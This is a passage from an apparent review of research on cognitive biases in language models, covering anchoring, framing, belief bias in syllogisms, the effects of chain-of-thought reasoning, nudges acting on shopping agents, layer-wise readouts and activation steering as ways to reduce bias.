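where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average options chosen in the control and second versions, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people shift. Suppose that a high number raises people's estimates, so $k$ is +1, and that it moves a model's average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-option scale. The score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. If the choice falls from 5.0 to 3.4 instead, the score is −0.16. Kraishan also analysed the size of the score with the sign removed, which is 0.16 in both cases, because both answers depend on something irrelevant.

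Kraishan requested thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. A budget is only a requested upper limit, so Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used. The table shows the averages.

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
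| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's thinking grew steadily with the budget, and it never came close to the larger limits. The service that passed on the requests converted all three of GPT-5.1's budgets into the same effort level. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest limit and kept thinking at a budget of zero, so Kraishan discarded their zero-budget answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists among the known failures that some models go on reasoning even when told to answer directly.

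The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their scores were 0.031 larger on average (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), a difference that could easily be chance ($p$ = .157). The average size of the scores was between 0.24 and 0.30 for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the interval allows for only a very small benefit from reasoning.

No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, but the length of its thinking hardly varied once thinking was on, so its result effectively compares no thinking with about 117 tokens. Claude's result is more useful because its weights stayed the same while its thinking went from none to several hundred tokens. The size of its bias stayed flat over that range.

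The main limit is that the amount of thinking varied little. Claude averaged at most 620 tokens, and the budgets barely changed how long DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 thought. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment can't show what much longer thinking would do. Kraishan also counted only the reasoning tokens that providers reported, so any reasoning an ordinary model wrote in its visible reply before choosing went uncounted.

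### Anchoring matches people and framing does not

The biases differed in direction. The table gives each bias's average score across all models and budgets, with $p$-values corrected for testing six biases at once.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or losses | −0.336 | .010 |
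| Loss aversion | Weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stay with a failing plan because they have invested in it | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | .256 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people. For framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, all seven showed the opposite of the human pattern. With only five scenarios per bias, though, only the anchoring and framing results are firm. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but that estimate is among the least certain because the effect's size varied so much across the five scenarios.

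More thinking did not weaken anchoring. Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The score fell on all five anchoring scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect. The drop just missed statistical significance ($p$ = .057).

The loss aversion scores may not measure bias. Kraishan points out that a decision maker who simply maximised the average outcome would produce the same reversal. If so, the two versions of these scenarios differ in something that matters, and a model that changes its choice between them may be reasoning well. Loss aversion contributes about a third of the average size of the scores, so some of the "bias" that thinking failed to reduce may not have been bias. The anchoring result does not depend on those scenarios.

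The reversed framing effect conflicts with earlier work. Chandramouli and Gernand found that framing shifted all six of their models in the same direction as people when the models had nothing else to read, and Payne found the same direction in sporting and military scenarios. Malberg and colleagues, who built the benchmark Kraishan's scenarios come from, also reported human-like shifts. Kraishan names three differences from their method: averaging ten answers instead of scoring single ones, using only five scenarios per bias, and testing models from 2025 or later.

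Two of these differences do little to explain the conflict with Chandramouli and Gernand, who also ran each version repeatedly and included a Qwen3 model, which leaned strongly in the human direction. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Chandramouli and Gernand's models chose between a certain result and a gamble, while Kraishan's picked a point on a scale in five management scenarios, which may share some quirk. All seven of Kraishan's models saw the same scenarios, so a shared quirk could make them all lean the same way, although Kraishan argues that chance in picking the scenarios would not. A difference in how the two teams coded each item's direction could also affect the results for every model. Other researchers can check the coding because Kraishan released the data.

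Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences has made models overcorrect for familiar human errors, but the experiment did not test this.

### Revising a conclusion when the evidence changes

Thinking made a large difference in a test of how models update their conclusions. Someone told that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, because birds normally do, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations of this kind with invented words, so that models could not rely on what they knew about penguins. Each turn adds one fact, and the model must say whether the conclusion still holds. In the harder conversations, which are about general rules and exceptions, the model must also say whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion.

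Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias on turns where the model had just accepted a conclusion. Their measure was the model's accuracy when a new fact supported the conclusion minus its accuracy when a new fact defeated it. On rules and exceptions, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 0.67 with thinking off and 0.01 with thinking on. The weights were the same, so thinking almost certainly reduced the gap.

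However, GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, and its gap was also 0.67. When a new fact defeated the conclusion, it correctly labelled the fact as weakening 95% of the time but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. It often seems not to have applied its own label to the conclusion. These errors rarely lasted, since it kept its original answer in only 2% of the conversations where the correct answer changed. Its gap was close to zero on simpler conversations about properties that members inherit from their category.

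The order of the questions mattered too. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, the gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking rose to 0.82. One Gemma model had seemed unbiased, with a gap of −0.01, but its gap was 0.26 in this order.

The gap may measure something other than confirmation bias. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 1, and so would one that always repeated its last answer. In Kraishan's scenarios on confirmation bias, every model leaned the opposite way, so the two tests probably measure different tendencies. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so the comparison with human belief revision remains open.

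### Causal judgements that have no single right answer

Written reasoning can also make a model's judgements more stable on questions with no correct answer. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 models the same 11 causal questions that 48 students at New York University had answered in an earlier experiment. In each question, two independent causes can produce the same effect. The questions omit how common or powerful the causes are, so there is no correct number, but a person's or a model's answers should still be consistent with each other.

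One test of fit is called explaining away. If the grass is wet, it may have rained or someone may have used a sprinkler. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the grass no longer needs another explanation. For causes $C_1$ and $C_2$ and an effect $E$, the strength of explaining away is

$$\mathrm{EA} = P(C_1 \mid E, \text{not } C_2) - P(C_1 \mid E, C_2)$$

Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect occurs exactly when at least one cause is present. If the effect occurs without $C_2$, then $C_1$ must be present, so the first probability is 1. If $C_2$ is present, the effect gives no information about $C_1$, so the second is ½. The strength is therefore 0.5.

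The figure from people's judgements was only about 0.1. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same tasks, found that 24 of 30 models exceeded the human figure. The models also mostly treated the two causes as independent, whereas people let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other even when they knew nothing about the effect.

Weak explaining away is not necessarily a mistake. Dettki and colleagues fitted the answers with a model in which each cause sometimes fails and the effect sometimes happens without either. If $b$ is the chance that the effect happens anyway and $m$ is the strength of each cause, then

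$$P(E \mid \text{one cause}) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m), \qquad P(E \mid \text{both}) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m)^2$$

With $b$ = 0.4 and $m$ = 0.5, the effect has a 70% chance with one cause and 85% with both. If each cause is again present half the time, the strength of explaining away is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.4} - \frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.7} \approx 0.09$$

Someone who suspects that other things can wet the grass could give the human answer and still be consistent. Most models answered as if the stated causes were nearly the only ones. Dettki and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail in real situations, where unmentioned causes are common.

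To see what disturbed the answers, they replaced the meaningful terms with random strings or added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and led some to treat the causes as connected. Asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave scattered answers when it had to reply immediately with a number, and much more uniform ones when it reasoned first. This is a gain under the definition of consistent reasoning, because the added text should not affect the answers.

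Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any condition, but it reasons by default, so its "direct" answers may also have involved reasoning. Like the syllogism experiments, the study mostly compares some reasoning with little or none, so it can't show that each further step helps. The students did not see the distracting text, so nobody knows whether they would have resisted it better than the models did.

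### Agents that shop with or without thinking

In September 2026, a shopping experiment found that thinking weakened one influence and strengthened another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are programs that let a language model operate a web browser by itself. The agents bought six items for a meal from a simulated grocery shop, choosing between two products for each item. For some agents, the shop had already selected one of the products, while for others, a label said that one had the highest customer satisfaction. Psychologists call such features nudges because they steer a choice without restricting it.

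Halimeh and colleagues classed the preselected product as a Type 1 nudge, which works without reflection, and the satisfaction label as a Type 2 nudge, which works only if the shopper takes in the information. They predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the label. Six models made 21,600 choices in total, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The table shows the percentage of choices in which agents chose the favoured product.

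| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50 | 49 |
| Preselected product | 92 | 86 |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96 | 98 |

Both predictions held on average, but the models differed widely. With high reasoning, the share of preselected products that Gemini 3.5 Flash kept fell from 84% to 48%, which is no more than chance, while GPT-5.4-mini went from following the satisfaction label 91% of the time to 99%. Larger models accounted for most of the drop with preselected products, and smaller models for most of the rise with the label.

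Following the label was probably not a bias. The user had asked the agent to pick its preferred product and gave no other criterion, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one brand of pasta. Halimeh and colleagues attached the label to each product equally often, so it carried no information in the experiment, but the agents could not have detected this. Preselection is a poorer guide to quality. On this reading, reasoning helped in both cases, because the models relied less on preselection and slightly more on the label.

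Halimeh and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one with people, who also responded to both nudges, but less strongly than the agents did. People who liked thinking hard were only slightly less swayed by preselected products, and not consistently. The human and model results don't conflict, because switching on a model's reasoning is a much bigger change than a difference in how much people enjoy thinking.

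### Reasoning that follows the first answer

Longer thinking can't correct a belief if the belief shapes the thinking. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for signs that beliefs shape reasoning in three small open models. They defined a model's prior belief as the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question before any reasoning, and counted the belief as strong when most of the probability was on one option.

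Wan and colleagues analysed Mistral-7B's answers to commonsense questions in detail. They found that when the model had a strong belief about the answer, its reasoning was shorter, explained the favoured answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to end at the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. They compare this to the way people look for evidence that supports what they already think.

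Some of this would happen without any bias, because a model is usually confident because the question is easy, and easy questions need little explanation. Wan and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain that way. They had one model read another's reasoning, choosing cases where the reasoning supported a different answer from the reader's own. The reader adopted that answer only 38% to 51% of the time when its initial belief was strong, compared with 57% to 83% when it was weak. Still, a confident reader may sometimes have been right to reject the reasoning.

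The pattern might also explain why written reasoning helps more with mathematics than with common sense. It raised the three models' accuracy on algebra problems by 13 to 28 points. On common sense questions, it lowered accuracy by 2 points for Mistral-7B, which had the strongest prior beliefs of the three, and raised it by 4 and 14 points for the others.

These models wrote one short chain each and, unlike reasoning models, were not trained to go back over their reasoning. But reasoning models can also write steps that don't matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a chain changes the chance of a given final answer. On 100 examples from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, with a cue added to the prompt, most of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, wrote had no real effect on its answer. In such a case, asking for more thinking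 would only produce more text before the same conclusion.

### Tasks on which deliberation does harm

Psychologists have found that deliberating, or putting thoughts into words, makes people worse at some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six of these tasks and asked whether a chain of thought would also hurt models' performance.

In one task, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They are often right but can't explain how they know, and trying to find the rules makes some of them worse at the task. Liu and colleagues built 4,400 such problems, each with 15 example strings. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

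| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a tenth of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same ones by answering directly. Reasoning may not account for all of the 36-point difference, since these are different models. The drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

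The parallel held on two more tasks. Describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it. Liu and colleagues tested six models with pictures of faces, and a chain of thought made all six less accurate. People who explain each example as they learn to sort things into groups are slower to learn exceptions, and models with a chain of thought also needed up to 331% more rounds of practice.

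It failed on the other three tasks:

- People are less likely to notice that two statements contradict each other after explaining how both could be true. A chain of thought generally helped models here. Liu and colleagues suggest that models know formal logic from their training, while most of the people did not.
- People judge how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. Models did about equally well either way, presumably because they have no sense of movement for words to interfere with.
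- People sometimes choose badly when they deliberate over options with many features, perhaps because they can't hold all the features in mind. Models can reread the whole list, and a chain of thought improved their choices.

The failures fit the rule that thinking in words hurts both people and models when the difficulty comes from words themselves, for example because they describe faces or subtle letter patterns poorly. It hurts only people when the difficulty comes from human memory or lack of training. But Liu and colleagues had largely derived this rule from the psychology beforehand, so the six tasks test the rule better than they test dual-process theory. The models also date from 2024, and none of these results show whether a reasoning model from 2026 would still do worse than an immediate answer on the letter strings.

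### Does a checkable answer make the difference?

Thinking may remove bias only from problems with a checkable answer. It often helped with syllogisms, bat-and-ball problems and DERELAB, which all have right answers, but not with Kraishan's management scenarios, which are matters of judgement.

The other evidence doesn't fit this division. The letter strings have right answers, yet reasoning lowered accuracy on them. Thinking also made Qwen3-32B much worse at altered puzzles with trivial solutions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models failed more often when they thought longer about what other people know or believe, and these questions also have right answers. Limiting the number of thinking tokens helped, which suggests the pattern is not only due to models thinking longer about hard questions. Dettki and colleagues' causal questions have no right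 answers, and reasoning made the models more consistent on them. Tang found that extended thinking helped with trick questions about what someone socially means and hurt on some about simple physics, though with only five questions of each kind.

Whether longer thinking removes a bias may depend on whether working through the problem can expose the mistake. Checking the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem shows that the prices don't add up, and a counterexample shows that an argument is invalid. Anchoring and framing errors appear only when the answers to two versions of a prompt are compared, so more careful thought about one version may not reveal them. If an irrelevant number raises a model's estimate, working through that prompt alone can't show that the estimate would have been lower without the number.

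If this is right, having a model restate the question without the number, or in the opposite frame, should help more than a larger thinking budget. Kraishan's instruction to repeat the numbers does not test this idea, because it draws attention to the anchor without removing it. Lee and colleagues' prompt with the reversed default came closer to testing it and made the bias worse, but that prompt asked for a tentative answer first.

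### Models that set their own thinking length

The newest models vary how long they think from one request to the next. According to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude considers how complex each request is and may answer a simple factual question without thinking. Developers can make thinking more or less likely by choosing an effort level, from low to max. A prompt can also encourage thinking on that turn with "Please think hard before responding" or suppress it with "Answer directly without deliberating".

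OpenAI's documentation likewise describes models that use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every effort level. GPT-5.1 already did this, as Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 for developers with adaptive reasoning capability* reported, and that may partly explain why it used so few tokens on Kraishan's scenarios.

Halimeh and colleagues write that language models do not switch between fast and slow processing on their own the way people do. The documentation shows that some models now do something similar. A single network reads the prompt and, depending on the context, either answers at once or reasons first. This switching is much plainer in the models' behaviour than anything Lampinen and colleagues could observe in 2022, when the models wrote no reasoning.

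Choosing to think longer doesn't by itself settle a conflict between two answers, which is the arbitration that Lampinen and colleagues had in mind. The trigger for longer thinking may also differ between models and people. On De Neys's account, people start to deliberate when two intuitions are about equally strong, whereas Anthropic's page describes a judgement about complexity. The difference would matter most on trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem, which looks simple but has a tempting wrong answer. A model that saves its thinking for complex requests might not think longer about such a question.

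Researchers could compare how often a model chooses to think about the bat-and-ball problem with how often it chooses to think about a version of the same length in which the tempting answer is correct. If it thinks more often about the original, it is responding to something like a conflict between the tempting answer and the correct one. If it thinks equally often about both, it is probably responding to how hard the question looks.

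Other tests are becoming harder to run. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject requests for a fixed thinking budget, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore use that setting to test how those two models would answer without thinking. The experiments on syllogisms used this method to uncover a bias that the final answers no longer showed. When a model controls how long it thinks, long thinking may also accompany wrong answers simply because the model thinks longer about hard questions. The survey of reasoning models reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that current models are poor at matching their effort to a problem's difficulty.

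## What happens inside the model, and what training puts there

Behavioural experiments alone can't show whether a language model has learned to arbitrate between competing answers, as Lampinen and colleagues suggested, or always adds up the support from logic and belief in the same way. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network. This requires access to the weights, so the evidence comes from open models rather than the leading closed ones.

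A transformer has a stack of layers, from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. For each token of the text, it holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes an update from these numbers and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers can also apply this final step to the activations after an earlier layer to get a provisional answer, the one the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

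### Provisional answers in the middle layers

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested whether a tempting wrong answer leads in a model's middle layers before the correct one overtakes it. They read out provisional answers from 18 models trained only to predict text. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "The capital of Illinois is". The capital is Springfield, but Chicago is tempting because it is the state's largest city. Other questions had only a weak competitor, such as Marseilles for the capital of France.

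At each layer $\ell$, the lead of the correct answer is

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{tempting})$$

Let $m$ be the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ in any layer, and $L$ the last layer. If $m$ is below zero, the "change of mind" is

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m$$

and otherwise it is zero. The "time to decision" is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the end. If the model ends on the tempting answer, it gets the maximum, $L$.

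Suppose a model with six layers has leads of −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The lowest lead is −2 and the last is positive, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2, and the time to decision is 4. If the last lead were −0.5 instead, the model would answer Chicago, but its change of mind would still be 1.5. The measure therefore records a move away from the tempting answer, whether or not the model ends up giving the correct one.

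Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, both for capitals and for animals that are easy to misclassify, such as whales. For capitals, OLMo 2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar progression in the final answers of successive GPT models.

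Hu and colleagues used syllogisms written by Lampinen and colleagues, and the change of mind was not reliably higher when belief and logic conflicted. It also did not show the expected pattern on a test of gender bias, in which a sentence says that a carpenter is somebody's grandmother and the model must continue with "woman". The time to decision tended to be longer in these cases, but that may only mean that the models were wrong more often, since every wrong answer is assigned the maximum time.

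So the evidence that a tempting answer leads at first and then loses in the late layers comes mostly from fact recall. There is no such evidence for belief bias, which the idea of arbitration was meant to explain. The method may have hidden it. For example, if the middle layers leaned towards the word "valid" for every argument, the leading answer would often change in later layers, with or without a conflict. Medium-sized models did show larger shifts than others even on questions without a tempting answer.

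Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recorded every keystroke while 56 people typed the names of capitals, and they used existing recordings of people's mouse movements as they classified animals. In many cases, the way a model's provisional answers developed from layer to layer helped predict people's accuracy and hesitation, even after the researchers accounted for the model's final probabilities. The same questions therefore tend to be hard for both people and models, though larger models did not always predict people's behavior better.

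Even a clear switch from Chicago to Springfield between layers would not prove arbitration. Large cities appear in a lot of text, so support for Chicago may build up in earlier layers than support for Springfield. A network that only added up this support as it arrived would favour Chicago first and Springfield later, without any mechanism for choosing between them.

### Hurried people and shortened computation

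If a model's middle layers hold an unfinished answer, reading it out might be like making a person answer early. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, tested this with a row of five lights. Each pair of neighbouring lights was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. People learned the links between neighbours, then had to predict any light from any other. Half of the 162 people had five seconds for each prediction.

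Prystawski and Goodman expected time pressure to stop people from reasoning in steps. Hurried people would then still do well on neighbouring lights, which they had practised, and drop to guessing on distant ones. The alternative was that hurried people take the same steps but make more mistakes at each one. Two mistakes cancel out, because a light is either on or off, so with an error rate of $p$ per step the chance of a correct answer after $n$ steps is

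$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 + (1 - 2p)^n}{2}$$

An error rate of 10% gives 90% correct after one step and 70% after four. An error rate of 25% gives 75% and 53%.

The results looked much more like the alternative. Hurried people did worse at every distance, including on neighbouring lights. Prystawski and Goodman then trained small eight-layer transformers on pairs of neighbouring lights and had them predict each light along the row in turn. When the researchers read out the predictions after layer 4 instead of layer 6, accuracy fell much as it had in hurried people. Reducing the computation per step was enough to produce the effect, without a second way of thinking.

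The experiment can't show how people or models resist a tempting answer, because the lights task doesn't include one. Prystawski and Goodman also accept that people who reasoned carefully until time ran out might produce the same results. But the idea of weaker steps raises a doubt about Evans and Stanovich's argument that belief bias would fall along with accuracy if time pressure merely made a task harder. If belief has its effect at once while support for the logical answer builds up gradually, cutting the process short would weaken only that support, and bias would rise as accuracy fell.

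### Validity and believability overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for belief bias in the activations themselves. They took the activations at the last token before the answer, averaged them over all the arguments that a model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{"valid"}} - \mu_{\text{"invalid"}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers computed a believability direction in the same way. They showed the model single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" and subtracted the average activation for statements it called false from the average for those it called true.

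Researchers can use such a direction as a steering vector, adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs. Adding the validity direction in a late layer turned nearly all "invalid" answers into "valid" ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. Steering in early layers had almost no effect.

The directions for validity and believability were similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between validity and believability averaged 0.48 to 0.64 over the layers where steering worked well. As a check, Bertolazzi and colleagues also computed directions for whether a request is harmful and whether one term is broader than another. Their cosines with validity lay between −0.17 and 0.13.

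Across ten models and several prompts, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between the validity and believability directions ($p$ = .017). The directions were also partly interchangeable. In some late layers of almost every model, steering with the believability direction reversed most judgments of validity, and steering with the validity direction reversed most judgments of truth.

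Part of the similarity may come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues computed the directions. They sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, which were already biased. Judging by the published accuracies, about two thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had believable conclusions, compared with a little over a third of those it classified as invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would therefore mix some believability into the validity direction, even if the network stored the two separately. This alone would make a more biased model show more similarity.

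This can't be the main source of the overlap, because chain of thought nearly eliminated the content effect without significantly changing the similarity between the two directions across the ten models ($p$ = .625). Models must therefore shift from biased to consistent answers in some way other than by making the two directions less similar.

Perhaps both directions contain a general tendency to approve. "Valid" and "true" are both ways of saying yes, but "broader" and "narrower" are not. A better check would use an unrelated question with an approving answer, such as whether a sum is correct. If the direction for that question were just as close to the validity direction, the overlap would have little to do with belief.

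The activations also suggest how chain of thought might help even though the overlap remains. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small influence from belief could change the answer. After written reasoning, the arguments formed tight groups far from the boundary, so the same influence could rarely change the answer. A network that only adds up support would behave this way if the written steps had strengthened the case for the logical answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only at the last token before the answer, so they could not follow how this happened during the reasoning.

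### Turning the bias down by hand

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a vector to remove the bias. They averaged a model's activations over the prompts that asked about validity and subtracted the average over the prompts that asked about truth. Adding 1.5 times this vector to layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B reduced the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, without the model writing out any reasoning.

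The vector made the model less biased, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. If Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the four kinds of argument as they did elsewhere, accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% where belief and logic conflicted, but fell from 99% to about 86% where they agreed. The vector removed belief's helpful effect as well as its harmful one. With chain of thought, the model was slightly more biased than with the vector, but it was right 94.6% of the time.

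For Qwen3-14B, Bertolazzi and colleagues report a much larger gain in accuracy, from 86.54% to 96.70%, and a drop in the content effect from 21.3 points to 4.3. But they report the same 96.70% accuracy for this model with chain of thought, where it is the average of the four published scores. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the gain needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

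This vector comes closer to a control mechanism than anything else in these experiments. It represents the difference between being asked about logic and being asked about truth, and strengthening it reduced the influence of belief. Nobody has shown that the model itself adjusts the vector when the prompt changes. To test that, researchers could check whether the vector is stronger in an unaltered model under the prompts that reduce bias. They could then remove it and see whether those prompts still reduce bias. The vector may also reflect irrelevant differences between the prompts, since the ones about validity were longer and contained premises.

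Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, instead made a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. Steering with this vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74% and reduced its bias, but the same method did not improve two models with 3 billion parameters. Steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and in the opposite direction on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to affect mainly the model's tendency to answer "valid", and less the influence of belief.

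Valentino and colleagues used this by choosing the direction of the push separately for each argument. They stored the activations for arguments whose validity they knew. For a new argument, their program found the stored activations most similar to its own, took a majority vote on whether the argument was valid, and pushed the model towards that verdict. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%.

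This shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model did not fully use in its answers. We learn little from it about how the model weighs logic against belief, because the program outside the network set the direction of the push.

Valentino and colleagues' bias scores are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues' scores include the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "valid" raises them. The two studies also used different arguments. Qwen2.5-7B's bias score was 5 points in one study and 42 in the other.

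The benefit did not carry over reliably to other kinds of reasoning. On a test of deduction from several premises, steering with the syllogism vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 50% to 54% but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 62% to 52%. On a test of whether a formally correct inference is also factually acceptable, none of the three models improved. If the vector made models rely on logic instead of belief in general, it should have helped more widely.

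### Replacing the words with letters

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Maraia, Valentino and colleagues tried to give a model the activations it would have had if an argument had no content. They paired arguments such as "All flowers need water" with versions such as "All X need Y", and trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the second version's activations from the first's. While the model was judging an argument, they blended the prediction into several of its middle layers.

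Each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by one minus its belief bias. A model with 80% accuracy and a bias of 25 points would score 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The table shows the scores in per cent for three models in English, along with those for chain of thought and for finetuning (further training on the task).

| Model | Unaltered | Chain of thought | Abstractors | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
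| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

Maraia and colleagues conclude that the content effect reflects a failure of control, which would mean that the models can judge the form of an argument but meaning interferes. If so, removing the meaning should raise a model's accuracy to its level on arguments made of letters. All six models in the study exceeded that level, by 4% to 17%, so the Abstractors must have added something beyond the removal of content.

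The extra help probably came from how the Abstractors were trained. Maraia and colleagues trained each one to move closer to abstract arguments with the correct verdict and away from those with the opposite verdict. An Abstractor could therefore learn to detect validity and supply the verdict to the model. A version trained only on matching pairs, without information about validity, would be a fairer test of whether content had been interfering with the model's reasoning.

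The Abstractors were trained only on English, but what they learned also applied to other languages. They raised the average score from 48% to 86% in six widely used languages, including Russian and Chinese, and from 52% to 68% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

### Why text might teach both patterns

Belief bias must come from training, because no one built it into these networks. Models may copy human mistakes, since people write most of the text that models learn from, and some of that text contains bad arguments for believable conclusions. Copying probably explains some responses to famous problems that appeared in the training text, such as Jev's response to the original disease problem.

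Models often make different mistakes from people, though, which suggests that copying is not the main cause. The students in the 1983 study and Qwen3-14B made nearly opposite errors on syllogisms, and models and people chose different wrong cards in the selection task.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest another cause. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises and therefore true conclusions, so models trained on that text may learn to treat believability as a sign of validity.

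Bayes' rule shows why this could happen even to a learner that makes no mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the valid arguments in the training text have true conclusions, but only half of the invalid ones do. A false conclusion then multiplies the odds that an argument is valid by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. If a model is 50% sure from the argument's form that it is valid, a false conclusion lowers that probability to about 17%. If the form makes the model 99% sure, the probability only falls to 95%.

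This account fits several of the results. It predicts little bias on easy problems and a lot on hard ones, which is what Lampinen and colleagues found. It also predicts trouble with valid arguments whose conclusions are unbelievable, since those are the ones that text rarely supplies. And it does not require an arbiter, because evidence combines by simple addition when expressed as logarithms of the odds:

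$$\log \text{odds(valid)} = \text{prior} + \text{evidence from form} + \text{evidence from believability}$$

The account leaves out the instruction. When a prompt tells a model to assume that the premises are true, believability stops being evidence, and its term should drop to zero. A model that lowered this term in response would be arbitrating in the sense of Lampinen and colleagues. Training might teach a model to do this, because the text includes both logic exercises and ordinary arguments, and a network predicts them better if it treats them differently. But instructions did little to reduce Chinchilla's bias on syllogisms, so if it had learned this at all, it had not learned it well.

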